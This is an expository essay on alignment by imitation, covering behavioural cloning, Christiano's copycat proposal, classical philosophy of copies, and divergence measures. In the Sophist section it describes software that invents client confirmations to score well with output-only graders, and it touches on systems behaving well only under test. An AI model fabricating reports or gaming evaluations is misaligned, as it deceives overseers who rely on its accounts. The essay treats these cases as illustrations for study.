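# Alignment by imitation: can a trained system be a faithful copy of the ideal it was trained to resemble?

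## The proposal: make a system safe by having it copy

Alignment by imitation is a family of proposals for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe by training it to behave like something trustworthy. The system may copy a person, a group of people, another AI system, or a character that developers have described in writing. The proposals are part of AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of the difficulty is in stating that intention, because a designer who writes down a goal tends to overlook edge cases, and the machine may then reach the goal in a way nobody wanted. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, explains the hope that showing the machine what to do is simpler and safer than scoring it on results.

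In the simplest version, the system predicts what its user would do in the current situation and does that. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called such a system a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He wrote that its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." The copycat will not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought this guarantee exceptionally simple and easy to understand, and it requires no theory of the system's goals. He nevertheless rejected the proposal because most realistic machines cannot match a person exactly, and the outcome then depends on which inexact copy training produces.

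Before rejecting the proposal, Christiano answered some objections that he found weaker, and his answers make it more definite. One objection is that a person is never "in the AI's situation". Christiano replies that we can imagine the user operating the AI by remote control, pursuing her own interests but producing outputs in exactly the AI's format. She will know things that the AI's sensors do not pick up, so the AI has to predict her behaviour from what it can observe. Another objection is that the user may be bad at the task, as most people would be at steering a robot arm joint by joint. In that case the AI could copy a person who already has the help of a simpler AI. Finally, predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve a problem. Christiano answers that the predictor may use any technique that helps, including a planning algorithm where the person would follow a plan. This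 is a large concession, because a predictor that contains a planner is less simple than the word "copycat" suggests.

In a follow-up essay on Arbital, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano described a training game in which the AI only tries to pass for the human, while the human alone decides how to achieve the task. The game doesn't reward the AI for any effect on the outside world. He thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

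### How a machine learns from a record

Suppose a manager wants software to answer her meeting invitations. She is the exemplar, the actual person, group or system whose behaviour supplies the training examples. Each example is a demonstration, a record of a situation and what she did in it. Here, the situation is an invitation and the state of her calendar. The software will be an imitator, a system trained to produce the outputs the exemplar would produce in the same situation.

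Ten of her records concern an invitation that clashes with another appointment. She declined seven times, proposed a new time twice, and accepted once by mistake. From these records the software learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Before training, the policy might give each of the three actions a probability of one third when there is a clash.

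Training usually measures the policy's error with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the exemplar did. If she declined and the policy had given declining a probability of 1/3, the loss is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. If the policy had given declining a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero.

The policy holds a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. A training step on a record of "decline" raises that action's score in proportion to one minus its probability (two thirds) and lowers each other score in proportion to that action's probability (one third). With a step size of 0.3, "decline" gains 0.2 and the others lose 0.1 each. The probability of declining rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and the loss on that record falls to 0.91. The next record may be the mistaken acceptance,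 which would partly undo the change. After many small steps, the changes cancel out on average when the policy gives 0.7 to declining, 0.2 to proposing a new time and 0.1 to accepting. The average loss is then about 0.80, the lowest possible on these ten records. A policy that always declined would do far worse, because log loss grows without limit as the probability given to a recorded action approaches zero.

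Fitting a policy to demonstrations in this way, by ordinary supervised learning with no trial and error, is called behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, write it as

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ a situation, $a$ the action taken in it, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the policy gives to that action. Choosing the policy with the highest average log-probability is the same as choosing the one with the lowest average log loss.

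The copy now makes the manager's mistake as often as she did. We therefore need to distinguish the exemplar from the ideal, which is the standard the developers want met and which the exemplar may fall short of. The manager wants software that never accepts a clashing meeting, but in her records she accepts one time in ten.

A real policy is usually a neural network rather than a separate table of scores for each situation. The network uses the same adjustable numbers in every situation, so a training step on one record also shifts the probabilities in situations that nobody recorded. This is why the software can answer an invitation unlike any in its records, and why the answer may be odd. Log loss measures the policy only where there are demonstrations. If the records come from an ordinary spring and the manager then falls seriously ill, the network will still produce probabilities, but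 no record shows whether they match hers. A difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called distribution shift. Sun and van der Schaar note that a learner that has only a fixed set of records and cannot interact further is unable to explore what would have followed from actions absent from those records.

The main alternative to copying is reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score, whether or not an exemplar would do it. If the software got a point for every hour it kept free in the calendar, it would soon learn to decline everything. The manager never did this and would be appalled to see it, but nothing in the training requires the software to follow the manager's example. RL can also find good behaviour that no exemplar ever showed, which is the reason many developers use it.

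Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model is the policy. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the text begins "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", adds it to the text, and then picks "blue". Each token in a document written by a person is therefore a demonstration of which action to take, with the text before it as the situation.

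### Acts, processes and descriptions

"Copying the manager" can mean different things. Suppose she refuses every meeting after three o'clock on Thursdays because she collects her son from school. The calendar shows the refusals but not the reason for them.

A system may copy the demonstrator's acts. It succeeds if, in every situation it meets in use, it gives each action the same probability she would, however it arrives at those probabilities. Behavioural cloning aims at this, and CeSIA describes it as replicating the demonstrator's behaviour as closely as possible, whatever her goals. A system can match every record it was trained on and still fail. Suppose she refuses meetings after three on Thursdays until the school holidays start. A system that had learned only "no meetings on Thursday after three" would keep refusing them during the holidays.

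A system may instead copy the process that produces the acts, including the goals. It succeeds if it responds to the considerations that move the manager and gives them the weight she does, so that the holidays change its answers for the same reason they change hers. Some methods attempt part of this. Procedure cloning trains on the expert's intermediate steps as well as the final action. If the expert is a search algorithm, the record can include each branch it tried and abandoned. CeSIA reports that this carries over better to test environments laid out differently from the training ones. But the method needs a record of the steps, and a manager's calendar does not record her reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer only the goal, by looking for a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would explain the observed behaviour. The system may then pursue that goal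 by more efficient means than the person used. A system that copies the goal faithfully can therefore act quite differently from the person, and the copycat's promise of doing nothing the user would not do no longer holds.

Or the manager may write a page describing the assistant she would like to have, one that protects her family's time, is generous to junior colleagues, and never invents an excuse. She does not fit this description herself, and perhaps nobody does. The assistant now succeeds if its conduct fits the description, including in cases she did not think of. There is no exemplar whose behaviour could settle a dispute about what the page requires. AI developers write such a document for their models, called a constitution (some developers say "model spec"), which describes the values and conduct they want a model to have.

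These kinds of success can conflict. If the manager sometimes invents excuses, a good behavioural clone will invent them too, and so fall short of the ideal on the page. Software that never invents an excuse meets that ideal but doesn't copy what she does.

### Where developers use imitation now

Imitation is an old and common way to train systems. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation*, pointed out that image-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He listed reinforcement learning among the exceptions.

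ALVINN, a driving system from the late 1980s, learned to mimic a human driver. Sun and van der Schaar give it as a case where a reward function would have been hard to write, since good driving is easier to show than to define. Roboticists have since built something close to Christiano's remote-control picture. Human operators steer a robot from a distance, the system records their motions, and developers train a policy to match them. *RL Token* (2026) calls behavioural cloning from large sets of demonstrations the dominant paradigm for general-purpose robot manipulation. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, also lists simulated interaction and feedback from real execution as sources of experience for these policies.

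Cloned policies have familiar limits. *EXIMO* (2026) starts from one that reliably performs short skills, such as picking up and placing an object, within its training distribution but struggles when a new task requires chaining them together. *EXIMO* then has another AI model direct the robot through longer tasks, trains on the resulting data, and finishes with RL. According to *RL Token*, the general motive for using RL is that practice can uncover faster or more robust strategies "that were never demonstrated." The copycat proposal's safety argument was meant to exclude such strategies.

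The largest use of imitation is in language models. In pre-training, a developer trains a model only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Its exemplar is everyone who wrote the text, from doctors to con artists. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, compares a base model to an author who has to understand many characters. The characters that a model can portray, with their traits and values, are called personas. In an example from the essay, a base model completes a short story in which a man writes a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job himself. Continuing such a story plausibly requires some representation of what the man wants, so training on acts alone may push a model some way toward the process that produced them.

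A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue the pattern. Developers now go further with post-training, which uses demonstrations, feedback and RL to turn a base model into an assistant. It teaches the model to portray a persona, called the Assistant, to users. Part of post-training is again behavioural cloning, on requests paired with good answers. Part of it may train the model to fit a constitution. Marks and colleagues view the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, as in part an attempt to create a new archetype for AI assistants, which post-training then draws out. Some of the traits they have in mind, such as being comfortable with being switched off, are rare in the people and fictional characters a model could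 otherwise copy.

### Imitators first, then changed by reinforcement

The frontier assistants of 2026 are first trained to imitate, and RL then changes them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial from July, describes a common pipeline for frontier models: pre-training on raw text, then fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training on preferences, usually by RL against a learned model of which answers people prefer. The first two stages use log loss on the next token. A related kind of RL rewards answers that a program can verify. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), from October, describes the field in the same terms and adds that the pipelines have become increasingly elaborate.

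The developers' own documents support this, though briefly. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it post-trained the model after pre-training, aiming for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution. The passage does not mention RL, but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model lists prompts and preference data used during RL as part of a text corpus of more than ten trillion tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced its flagship model in September, credits work on pre-training, RL and alignment. In the accompanying system card, OpenAI traces improvements in the model's alignment to changes ranging from what the pre-training data contained to how answers were graded during RL.

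How far RL moves a model away from imitation is an open question. On one view, post-training mostly elicits what the base model could already do, and the finished assistant is still a predictor, now predicting one particular character. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this view is too strong, and they report evidence on both sides. Language models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, as one would expect if post-training added little. But small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could weaken the elicitation view. However, post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression from working with these models daily, which they do not offer as a measurement, is that assistants did not become less persona-like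 that year.

Arguments about pure imitation therefore apply only partly to current assistants. They apply directly to a base model and to a policy cloned from demonstrations. For a model that has been through RL, they hold only to the extent that what it learned by imitation remains after that training, and some of its behaviour may be there only because it scored well.

### Before trusting a copy

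Someone deciding whether to rely on an imitator, such as the manager, would first want to know what counts as a close copy. Is software that errs slightly every day a closer copy of her than software that matches her for a year and then does something wild? If training can't produce an exact match, which near miss does it produce, and would she have chosen the same one? And since the software's own actions change the situations it faces later, do its small errors stay small?

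Can two systems also agree on every record and still have different goals, and could a test against a known original tell them apart? Does a model that has learned to predict a character acquire that character's goals, or does it only predict what the character would do? Could an accurate copy of a human being still be dangerous, given that it might work faster than the person and in thousands of instances?

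If the ideal exists only on paper, who or what decides whether the copy is faithful? And if people want a system that outperforms anyone it could imitate, how much can they keep of the original promise that it never does what the person it imitates would not do?

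## What makes one thing a good copy of another

The manager's first question was what counts as a close copy. Plato raised the same question about names and pictures in the fourth century BC. He gives a reason to reject the obvious standard, that a copy is better the less it leaves out.

### What an image leaves out

In Plato's *Cratylus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates and Cratylus discuss whether a name can be a good or bad imitation of the thing it names. Socrates compares names to sketches (431). A sketch is good if it reproduces all the colours and shapes, and one that omits or adds something is still a sketch, but a bad one. Cratylus objects that spelling doesn't work like this, because dropping a letter from a name makes it a different word.

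Socrates replies at 432 that such strictness suits numbers. If you take one away from ten, you get nine, which is a different number and not a poor version of ten. He says images are different, and so gives up the standard he started with. Suppose a god copied Cratylus's colour and form, as a painter does, and also his inner parts, warmth, movement, life and intellect. Cratylus agrees that the result would be a second Cratylus rather than an image of him.

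Every image therefore leaves something out, and an omission alone doesn't make one bad. Socrates says we need "some other principle of correctness", but he offers only a loose one. A name may contain a wrong letter, and a sentence a wrong word, so long as "the intrinsic quality of the thing named" remains. He does not say here how to recognise that quality.

When a copy has a job to do, the job largely determines which similarities matter. The manager doesn't need software with her voice or her taste in lunch, and Christiano's copycat copies only its user's outputs. But log loss doesn't measure how much an error matters to the manager. If the policy gave a refusal a probability of 0.5, the penalty is the same whether she was refusing a coffee or a meeting that clashed with a court hearing. Someone has to decide which differences are serious, then record the relevant information or weight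 the examples accordingly.

### Where the viewer stands

Plato's *Sophist*, in Fowler's 1921 translation, divides image-making into two kinds. The main speaker, the Stranger, first describes the making of likenesses (235), in which the maker follows the original's proportions in length, breadth and depth, and gives each part its proper colour. He then says that makers of very large works do not do this (236). The top of a huge statue is further from the viewer than the base, so in true proportion the upper parts would look too small. Sculptors therefore use whatever proportions look beautiful from the ground. The Stranger calls the result an appearance, because a person who could see the whole work properly would find that it does not resemble its subject.

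So the true likeness looks worse from the ground than the distorted statue does. A public that pays for what looks right will push sculptors to distort their statues, even if nobody wants to be deceived.

The same thing can happen when developers train a system against graders who see only its outputs. Suppose the manager's software has to move a hundred meetings and confirm each new time with a client, but can reach the client in only eighty cases. The graders read only the final reply to the manager, and they give one point if it reports a confirmed time and nothing if it reports failure. Software that reports truthfully scores 80. Software that contacts the clients it can reach and makes up the other twenty confirmations scores 100, and so does software that contacts nobody and makes up all hundred. The graders can't tell these last two apart, and reinforcement learning will favour either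 over the truthful one. If the graders could also read the log of calls and messages, they could penalise the false confirmations.

Behavioural cloning is closer to the making of likenesses. The manager's clone reached its lowest loss when it reproduced the proportions of her choices, mistakes included. If graders then read its replies one at a time, they would mark down each acceptance of a clashing meeting, and RL would push the probability of accepting one towards zero. The software would resemble the manager less but come closer to what she wants. Distortion is harmful when it hides something that people relying on the copy need. Cloning also copies from a particular viewpoint, because the calendar it learns from doesn't include her reasons.

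In Book X of Plato's *Republic* (in Paul Shorey's translation from the 1930s), Socrates also complains that imitators know little about what they imitate. At 597 he distinguishes three couches (many translations say beds). A god makes the couch itself, the one true pattern. A carpenter makes a particular couch, which falls short of the pattern, and a painter copies the carpenter's couch. These correspond loosely to the ideal, the exemplar and the imitator. At 598 Socrates adds that the same couch looks different from the side and from the front, and the painter copies only one of those looks. Socrates thinks painters can paint anything because they grasp only a small part of each object. A painter with no skill in carpentry can paint a carpenter who, at a distance, fools children and foolish adults. If someone tells us he has met a man who knows every craft, Socrates says, we should suspect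 that he met an imitator and could not tell imitation from knowledge.

Jessica Moss, writing on Plato, points out that this definition is hard to extend even to poetry. A poet does not work in a visual medium, so it is unclear what it would mean for him to copy things "as they appear". The definition may therefore not apply directly to a language model that writes like a doctor in the morning and a lawyer in the afternoon.

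In text, the appearance of a carpenter might be the kind of thing carpenters write. But Plato's painter needs only one view of the couch. If he also had to paint it from behind, from below, and as it would look after a heavy guest had sat over its weak leg, he would have to learn how couches hold together. A model that must continue any document it receives faces many requests of this kind, so its ability to imitate many things doesn't show that it knows only appearances. Researchers have, however, measured cases in which a model acquired an original's style without its substance.

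### Why likeness is not enough

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued against the idea that likeness makes one thing a picture of another. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of Florida International University lecture notes on the book, describes the view he rejected as the claim that A represents B to the extent that A resembles B. His first objection is that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetric. If A resembles B, then B resembles A to the same degree, but a portrait of Cratylus represents him without his representing the portrait. Identical twins resemble each other more than either resembles any painting, yet neither twin is a picture of the other.

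Another objection is that likeness is too easy to find. Nelson Goodman held that anything resembles anything else in some respect, and that the way we use a symbol determines which resemblances we notice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Goodman's Aesthetics*, 2005). His example is a tailor's swatch, which is a sample of the cloth's colour and texture. The swatch also has a size and a shape, but customers don't expect the suit to share them. A set of demonstrations is a sample in the same sense, and the manager's records don't include instructions about which of their features the software should copy.

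Goodman concluded that a picture works like a label, and that resemblance does not explain how it picks out its subject. According to a criticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he never explained why particular pictures denote what they do. In *Depiction and convention*, Ben Blumson (2008) agrees with Goodman that pictures are much like language but argues that depiction does depend on resemblance. Even if Blumson is right, the symmetry argument shows that resemblance alone cannot determine which of two similar things is the original.

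The developers of an imitator determine what it is a copy of. Suppose they train software to answer invitations as a manager would, and a colleague of hers happens to answer them exactly as she does. The software is still a copy of the manager, because the developers fitted it to the manager's records and correct it when it disagrees with her about what she would do. A similarity score can't show which of the two is the copy. After a year, the manager may have begun to answer as the software does, which would raise the score even though the software had learned nothing more about her.

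### Doing just acts and being just

Plato's images only have to look like something, whereas an imitator acts. In Book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what separates a person who does just things from a just person. He starts with a puzzle about his claim that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. Someone who does just acts seems to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically seems to be a grammarian already. If so, nobody could become just by doing just acts.

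Aristotle replies that the comparison fails even for grammar. A person can write something grammatical by chance, or because somebody told him what to write. He is a grammarian only when he does it from his own knowledge. Virtue requires more than craft does. The products of a craft are good in themselves, so they need only turn out a certain way, but a just act can turn out the right way without the agent having acted justly. To act justly, he must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Aristotle adds that for virtue, knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions count for everything.

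This solves the puzzle. A child who hands back extra change because her father told her to does what a just person would do, but not yet in the way a just person does it. After many such acts, she may come to do them as a just person does.

Aristotle's solution assumes a good deal about the child. In the first chapter of Book II he says that nature fits us to receive the virtues but doesn't give them to us. A stone lacks this capacity, so it wouldn't learn to rise even if you threw it upwards ten thousand times. The learner's feelings must also be trainable. Chapter 3 treats pleasure and pain as the sign of character, so a man who abstains from bodily pleasures but resents it is still self-indulgent. The practice must also be good, since playing the lyre produces both good and bad players.

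A neural network differs from Aristotle's stone in its outputs, since each training step shifts them a little. Aristotle's argument doesn't settle whether ten thousand such steps also produce anything like choosing an act for its own sake, because it relies on facts about human children. His third condition is easier to apply to a network, especially in F. H. Peters's translation, which Standard Ebooks publishes under the heading *Moral Virtue*. The wording there requires only a "formed and stable" character, and one can require software to be stable without deciding whether it has motives.

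### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for any copy:

- In which respects must it match the original?
- From whose viewpoint does it match?
- What inner cause produces the match?
- In which untried situations would the match continue?

Goodman explains the last of these with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if we observe it before a certain date and it is green, or if we do not observe it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support two conflicting predictions, that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and that they will be blue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Goodman thought that we expect green only because we are in the habit of using that word for predictions. The manager's Thursday refusals pose the same problem, since a rule about Thursdays and a rule about term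 time both fit them until the holidays begin. Most people would guess the term-time rule once they heard about her son, because they share her habits of thought about schools. A network may or may not have picked up those habits from its training.

How closely a forged signature has to match the real one depends on who checks it. A bank clerk glances at the shape, while a document examiner looks at pressure and hesitation under a microscope. But a signature matters because its owner agreed to what the paper says, and a forgery lacks that cause however good it looks. Goodman called an art "autographic" when even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his examples include a Madonna by Raphael, where only the canvas Raphael painted is genuine. Signatures seem to belong in the same class. The untried situations here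 are the papers the owner would have refused to sign, which the forger would sign anyway. When a secretary signs for a manager with her permission, the mark looks nothing like the manager's signature, but it is a better substitute for it than a forgery.

**An understudy** has to match the lead actor's words, moves and timing. He is the kind of copyist the Stranger describes in Plato's *Sophist* (267), an imitator who uses his own body and voice as the instrument. He need not have the same face or take the lead's place offstage. The other actors see him more closely than the audience does, and they depend on his cues. His inner state may differ from the lead's and certainly from the character's, since he can play a grieving king while feeling cheerful. (Whether a language model that plays a character is like an actor in this respect is disputed.) But he does need to understand the scene. The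 inner cause of his performance matters mainly because it affects what he does when something goes wrong. If another actor skips a page, an understudy who learned his part as a string of sounds will be lost, while one who knows what the king wants at that moment can find his way back.

Suppose the god in the *Cratylus* makes an exact duplicate of the manager. The duplicate matches her in every respect and from every viewpoint, including her doctor's. The inner cause of her conduct also matches if that means how she works inside now, but not if it means how she came to be this way, since the duplicate never lived through the years she remembers. She would respond to an untried situation as the manager would if placed in exactly the same one, but the two can't be in the same place at once. On the first Thursday both leave at three to collect the boy, and from then on their experiences differ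 and the match weakens. Even though the duplicate is the most faithful copy possible, she isn't what the manager asked for, because she still accepts one clashing meeting in ten and has no particular wish to spend her days answering somebody else's invitations.

### When outward conduct is enough

A practical person may object that safety depends only on what a system does. If the software answers every invitation properly, the manager need not care about its reasons, just as someone crossing a bridge need not care about the builder's motives. Aristotle's remark about the crafts supports this objection. If we want only good products from the software, it is enough that the products have a certain character.

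The objection is right if "conduct" means what the system does in every situation it will ever meet. Software that matched the manager in all of them would do nothing she would not do, whatever went on inside it. But people observe the system's conduct only in the cases they tried, and even then they see only what is visible from their position.

The software's inner workings hardly matter if it only drafts replies, the manager reads each one before it goes out, and each draft contains everything she needs to judge it. Her check then covers new situations too. Testing can also be enough when the tests resemble use and an occasional failure is tolerable. Software that fails in 1% of cases would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without an error, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about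 1% on cases of that kind.

Good behavior in one kind of case is no evidence about other kinds. If software handles three hundred of a manager's invitations well during term time, that doesn't show how it will handle them in the holidays. A grader who never sees the call log can't detect an invented call, however many replies she reads. A system that could tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test. In these conditions, the inner cause of the behavior matters for safety because it helps determine what the system does when nobody has checked. Knowing the cause still wouldn't be enough to show that the system will behave well. Software that really did aim to protect the manager's time with her family might decline an unfamiliar three o'clock call from her son's school.

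## When an exact copy is impossible, which approximation does training choose?

The copycat is guaranteed to do nothing its user wouldn't do only if it matches the user exactly. Christiano argues in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, that an exact match is rarely possible because people and machines have such different abilities. A machine that is superhuman in many respects may still be unable to match a person in others. The inexact copy that training produces depends on how the developers measure closeness.

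### A robot that learns to fail

In Christiano's example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after she adds the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can reproduce her collapses almost exactly. Anyone who wants the blocks stacked would prefer that the robot stack them slowly. But Christiano says that under many natural definitions of the best copy, the robot should fail every time.

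We can check this with arithmetic. Each trial ends in a quick success, a slow success or a collapse. The person's trial ends in result $x$ with probability $h(x)$, and the robot's with probability $r(x)$. She succeeds quickly with probability 0.95, never succeeds slowly, and has a collapse with probability 0.05. We compare three robots. The failing robot's tower always collapses. The slow robot succeeds slowly 95% of the time, and its tower collapses the other 5%. The flawless robot always succeeds slowly.

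The simplest measure of closeness is how often the robot and the person would get the same result in separate trials. The failing robot matches her whenever she fails, which is 5% of the time. The slow robot matches her only when both fail, which is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of the time.

A more common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,h) = \sum_x r(x)\,\ln\frac{r(x)}{h(x)}$$

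This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the robot does something and how often the person does it, averaged over what the robot does. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two behave identically. The failing robot's towers collapse twenty times as often as the person's, so its divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The slow robot's divergence is infinite because the robot often does something the person never does.

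The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities. It takes the average of the two distributions, $m = (h+r)/2$, finds the KL divergence of each distribution from $m$, and averages the two results. It runs from zero to ln 2, about 0.693. For the failing robot, $m$ gives 0.475 to quick success and 0.525 to collapse, so the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.475} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.525}\right] + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{1}{0.525} \approx 0.593$$

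The slow robot and the person collapse equally often and otherwise never overlap, which gives 0.95 × ln 2, or about 0.658.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0.95 for both the failing robot and the slow one. Suppose a judge sees one trial, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. If she guesses whose it is as well as possible, she will be right 97.5% of the time, whichever robot is used.

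All three robots have infinite log loss because none can stack quickly, so each gives zero probability to quick success, the result in 95% of the records. We can compare them by giving each policy a probability of 0.001 for anything it would otherwise never do. The quick successes then add 6.56 to each robot's loss. The collapses add almost nothing for the failing robot, 0.15 for the slow one and 0.35 for the flawless one.

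| Measure | Failing robot | Slow robot | Flawless robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the same result as the person | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| KL divergence, robot to human | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.593 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Log loss, with the 0.001 floor | 6.56 | 6.71 | 6.91 |

The slow robot doesn't rank above the failing one on any of these measures, and the flawless robot ranks last or joint last on all of them. The failing robot never does anything the person wouldn't do, which is what a copycat is supposed to guarantee. But its owner wants slow stacking, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that an inexact copy comes with no guarantee of doing only what the person would do, and that we shouldn't want one.

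A language model can be in the robot's position. Suppose a doctor looks up every dose and writes the exact figure in her notes, and a model trained on those notes can't work out the dose of a rare drug. If four doses seem equally likely, the model minimizes log loss by giving each a probability of a quarter. Saying that it needs to check would serve the reader better, but the model gives that response almost no probability because the doctor never wrote it.

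Christiano's remote-control picture removes the difficulty when the obstacle is the robot's body. If the person had steered the robot's own arm, she would have needed ten seconds as well, and the records would be full of slow successes. Remote control doesn't help if the network is too small to learn her technique or has seen too few demonstrations. A better predictor will have the problem less often, because there is less it can't copy. But the problem returns if the exemplar is a person working with AI helpers, since the combination is harder to match than the person alone.

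### Drivers who swerve both ways

Even when every demonstration is sensible, the closest copy may be a compromise that no demonstrator would choose. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The cloned policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so training can only move its centre. The best fit puts that centre between left and right, which steers the clone into the obstacle.

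With the width fixed, log loss depends on the average squared distance between the centre and the recorded angles. Suppose half the records show 30 degrees left and half show 30 degrees right. A centre at 30 degrees right matches half of them and misses the others by 60 degrees, so the average squared distance is 1,800. A centre at straight ahead misses every record by 30 degrees, which gives an average of 900, the lowest possible.

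A policy that could assign half its probability to each side would not have to compromise, but it would need to keep to the side it chose. If it chose again at random every tenth of a second, the car would go roughly straight ahead.

Minimising log loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,r)$, where $h$ is the exemplar's policy and $r$ is the learner's. This heavily penalises a learner that gives too little probability to something the exemplar did, but has no explicit penalty for doing things she never did. Ke and colleagues recommend $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,h)$ instead, which does penalise those additions. In one of their tests, the expert chooses action a or b equally often and never chooses c. The learner can always choose a, always choose b, or follow a mixed policy that usually chooses c. Suppose the mixed policy gives a and b 1% each. Its log loss is 4.6,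 while always choosing a has infinite loss. Under $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,h)$, always choosing a scores 0.69 and the mixed policy scores infinity. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with a bad square in the middle. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,h)$ selected one of the expert's routes, while minimising log loss or Jensen-Shannon divergence selected an unsafe policy in between.

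This works for the drivers because either side is safe. For the blocks, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,h)$ was 3.0 nats for the failing robot and infinite for the slow one. Minimizing it restricts a policy to what the exemplar did, including her failures.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,h)$ is also hard to estimate. Developers have samples of the exemplar's actions, but they don't know how likely she was to take a new action that the learner tries. Ke and colleagues note that a good estimate may need exponentially many samples. Their larger tests, on simulated robots, don't show whether the method handles swerving, because the demonstrations came from an RL policy that did the task in only one way. In these tests, training was reliable only after they mixed in some of the true reward.

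### Scoring the result or the resemblance

Christiano's most obvious remedy is to train the robot to maximise a score, even if the purpose is still to imitate. Developers could give the robot a point for each tower that stands. The failing robot would average 0, the slow robot 0.95 and the flawless robot 1, which matches the owner's order of preference. Developers could also infer the score from the demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning. But the person giving the demonstrations never had to choose between a quick, shaky tower and a slow, firm one, so developers can't tell from her records how much speed matters to her.

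Scoring outcomes brings back the danger that copying was meant to avoid. A robot that earns points for standing towers might glue the blocks together. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites several results suggesting that extremely successful maximisation is itself a bad sign. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, when resources are limited, maximising a score that covers only some of what people care about can make the overall outcome arbitrarily bad. Turner and colleagues found in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power, which they define as the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal.

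Developers could instead ask a rater to score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. She would score slow stacking almost as highly as quick stacking, because she knows the point was to build a tower. But like Plato's viewer on the ground, she can judge only what she sees from her position. If her camera shows only the front of the tower, she will give full marks to a tower propped up from behind. Christiano thought maximising such scores was a sensible fallback, and the only one that people really understood at the time, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation.

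### Training against a discriminator

A discriminator is a second model that learns to tell the copy from the original, while the imitator learns to fool it. Nobody has to write down a formula for resemblance, but the training still implies one. Ke and colleagues show that generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known method of this kind, essentially minimises Jensen-Shannon divergence. By that measure, the failing robot is a closer copy than the slow one.

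Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. The discriminator may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The AI may then spend its time chasing stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano proposes that the human change her behaviour. She must still do the task, but she also tries to make the discriminator classify her as the AI. In the video game, she would stop collecting stars. With the blocks, she would notice that the discriminator classifies any three-second tower as hers, and start taking ten seconds. If she still fails on 5% of trials, the slow robot now matches her exactly, with a divergence of zero, while the failing robot's divergence stays at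 3.0 nats.

Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* explains why a cautious imitator needs this help. A "conservative" imitator has to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large class. The slow robot does worse than the expert on speed, and the failing robot does worse on towers, so neither meets this requirement until the expert slows down. A "liberal" imitator would instead infer the expert's goals and pursue them.

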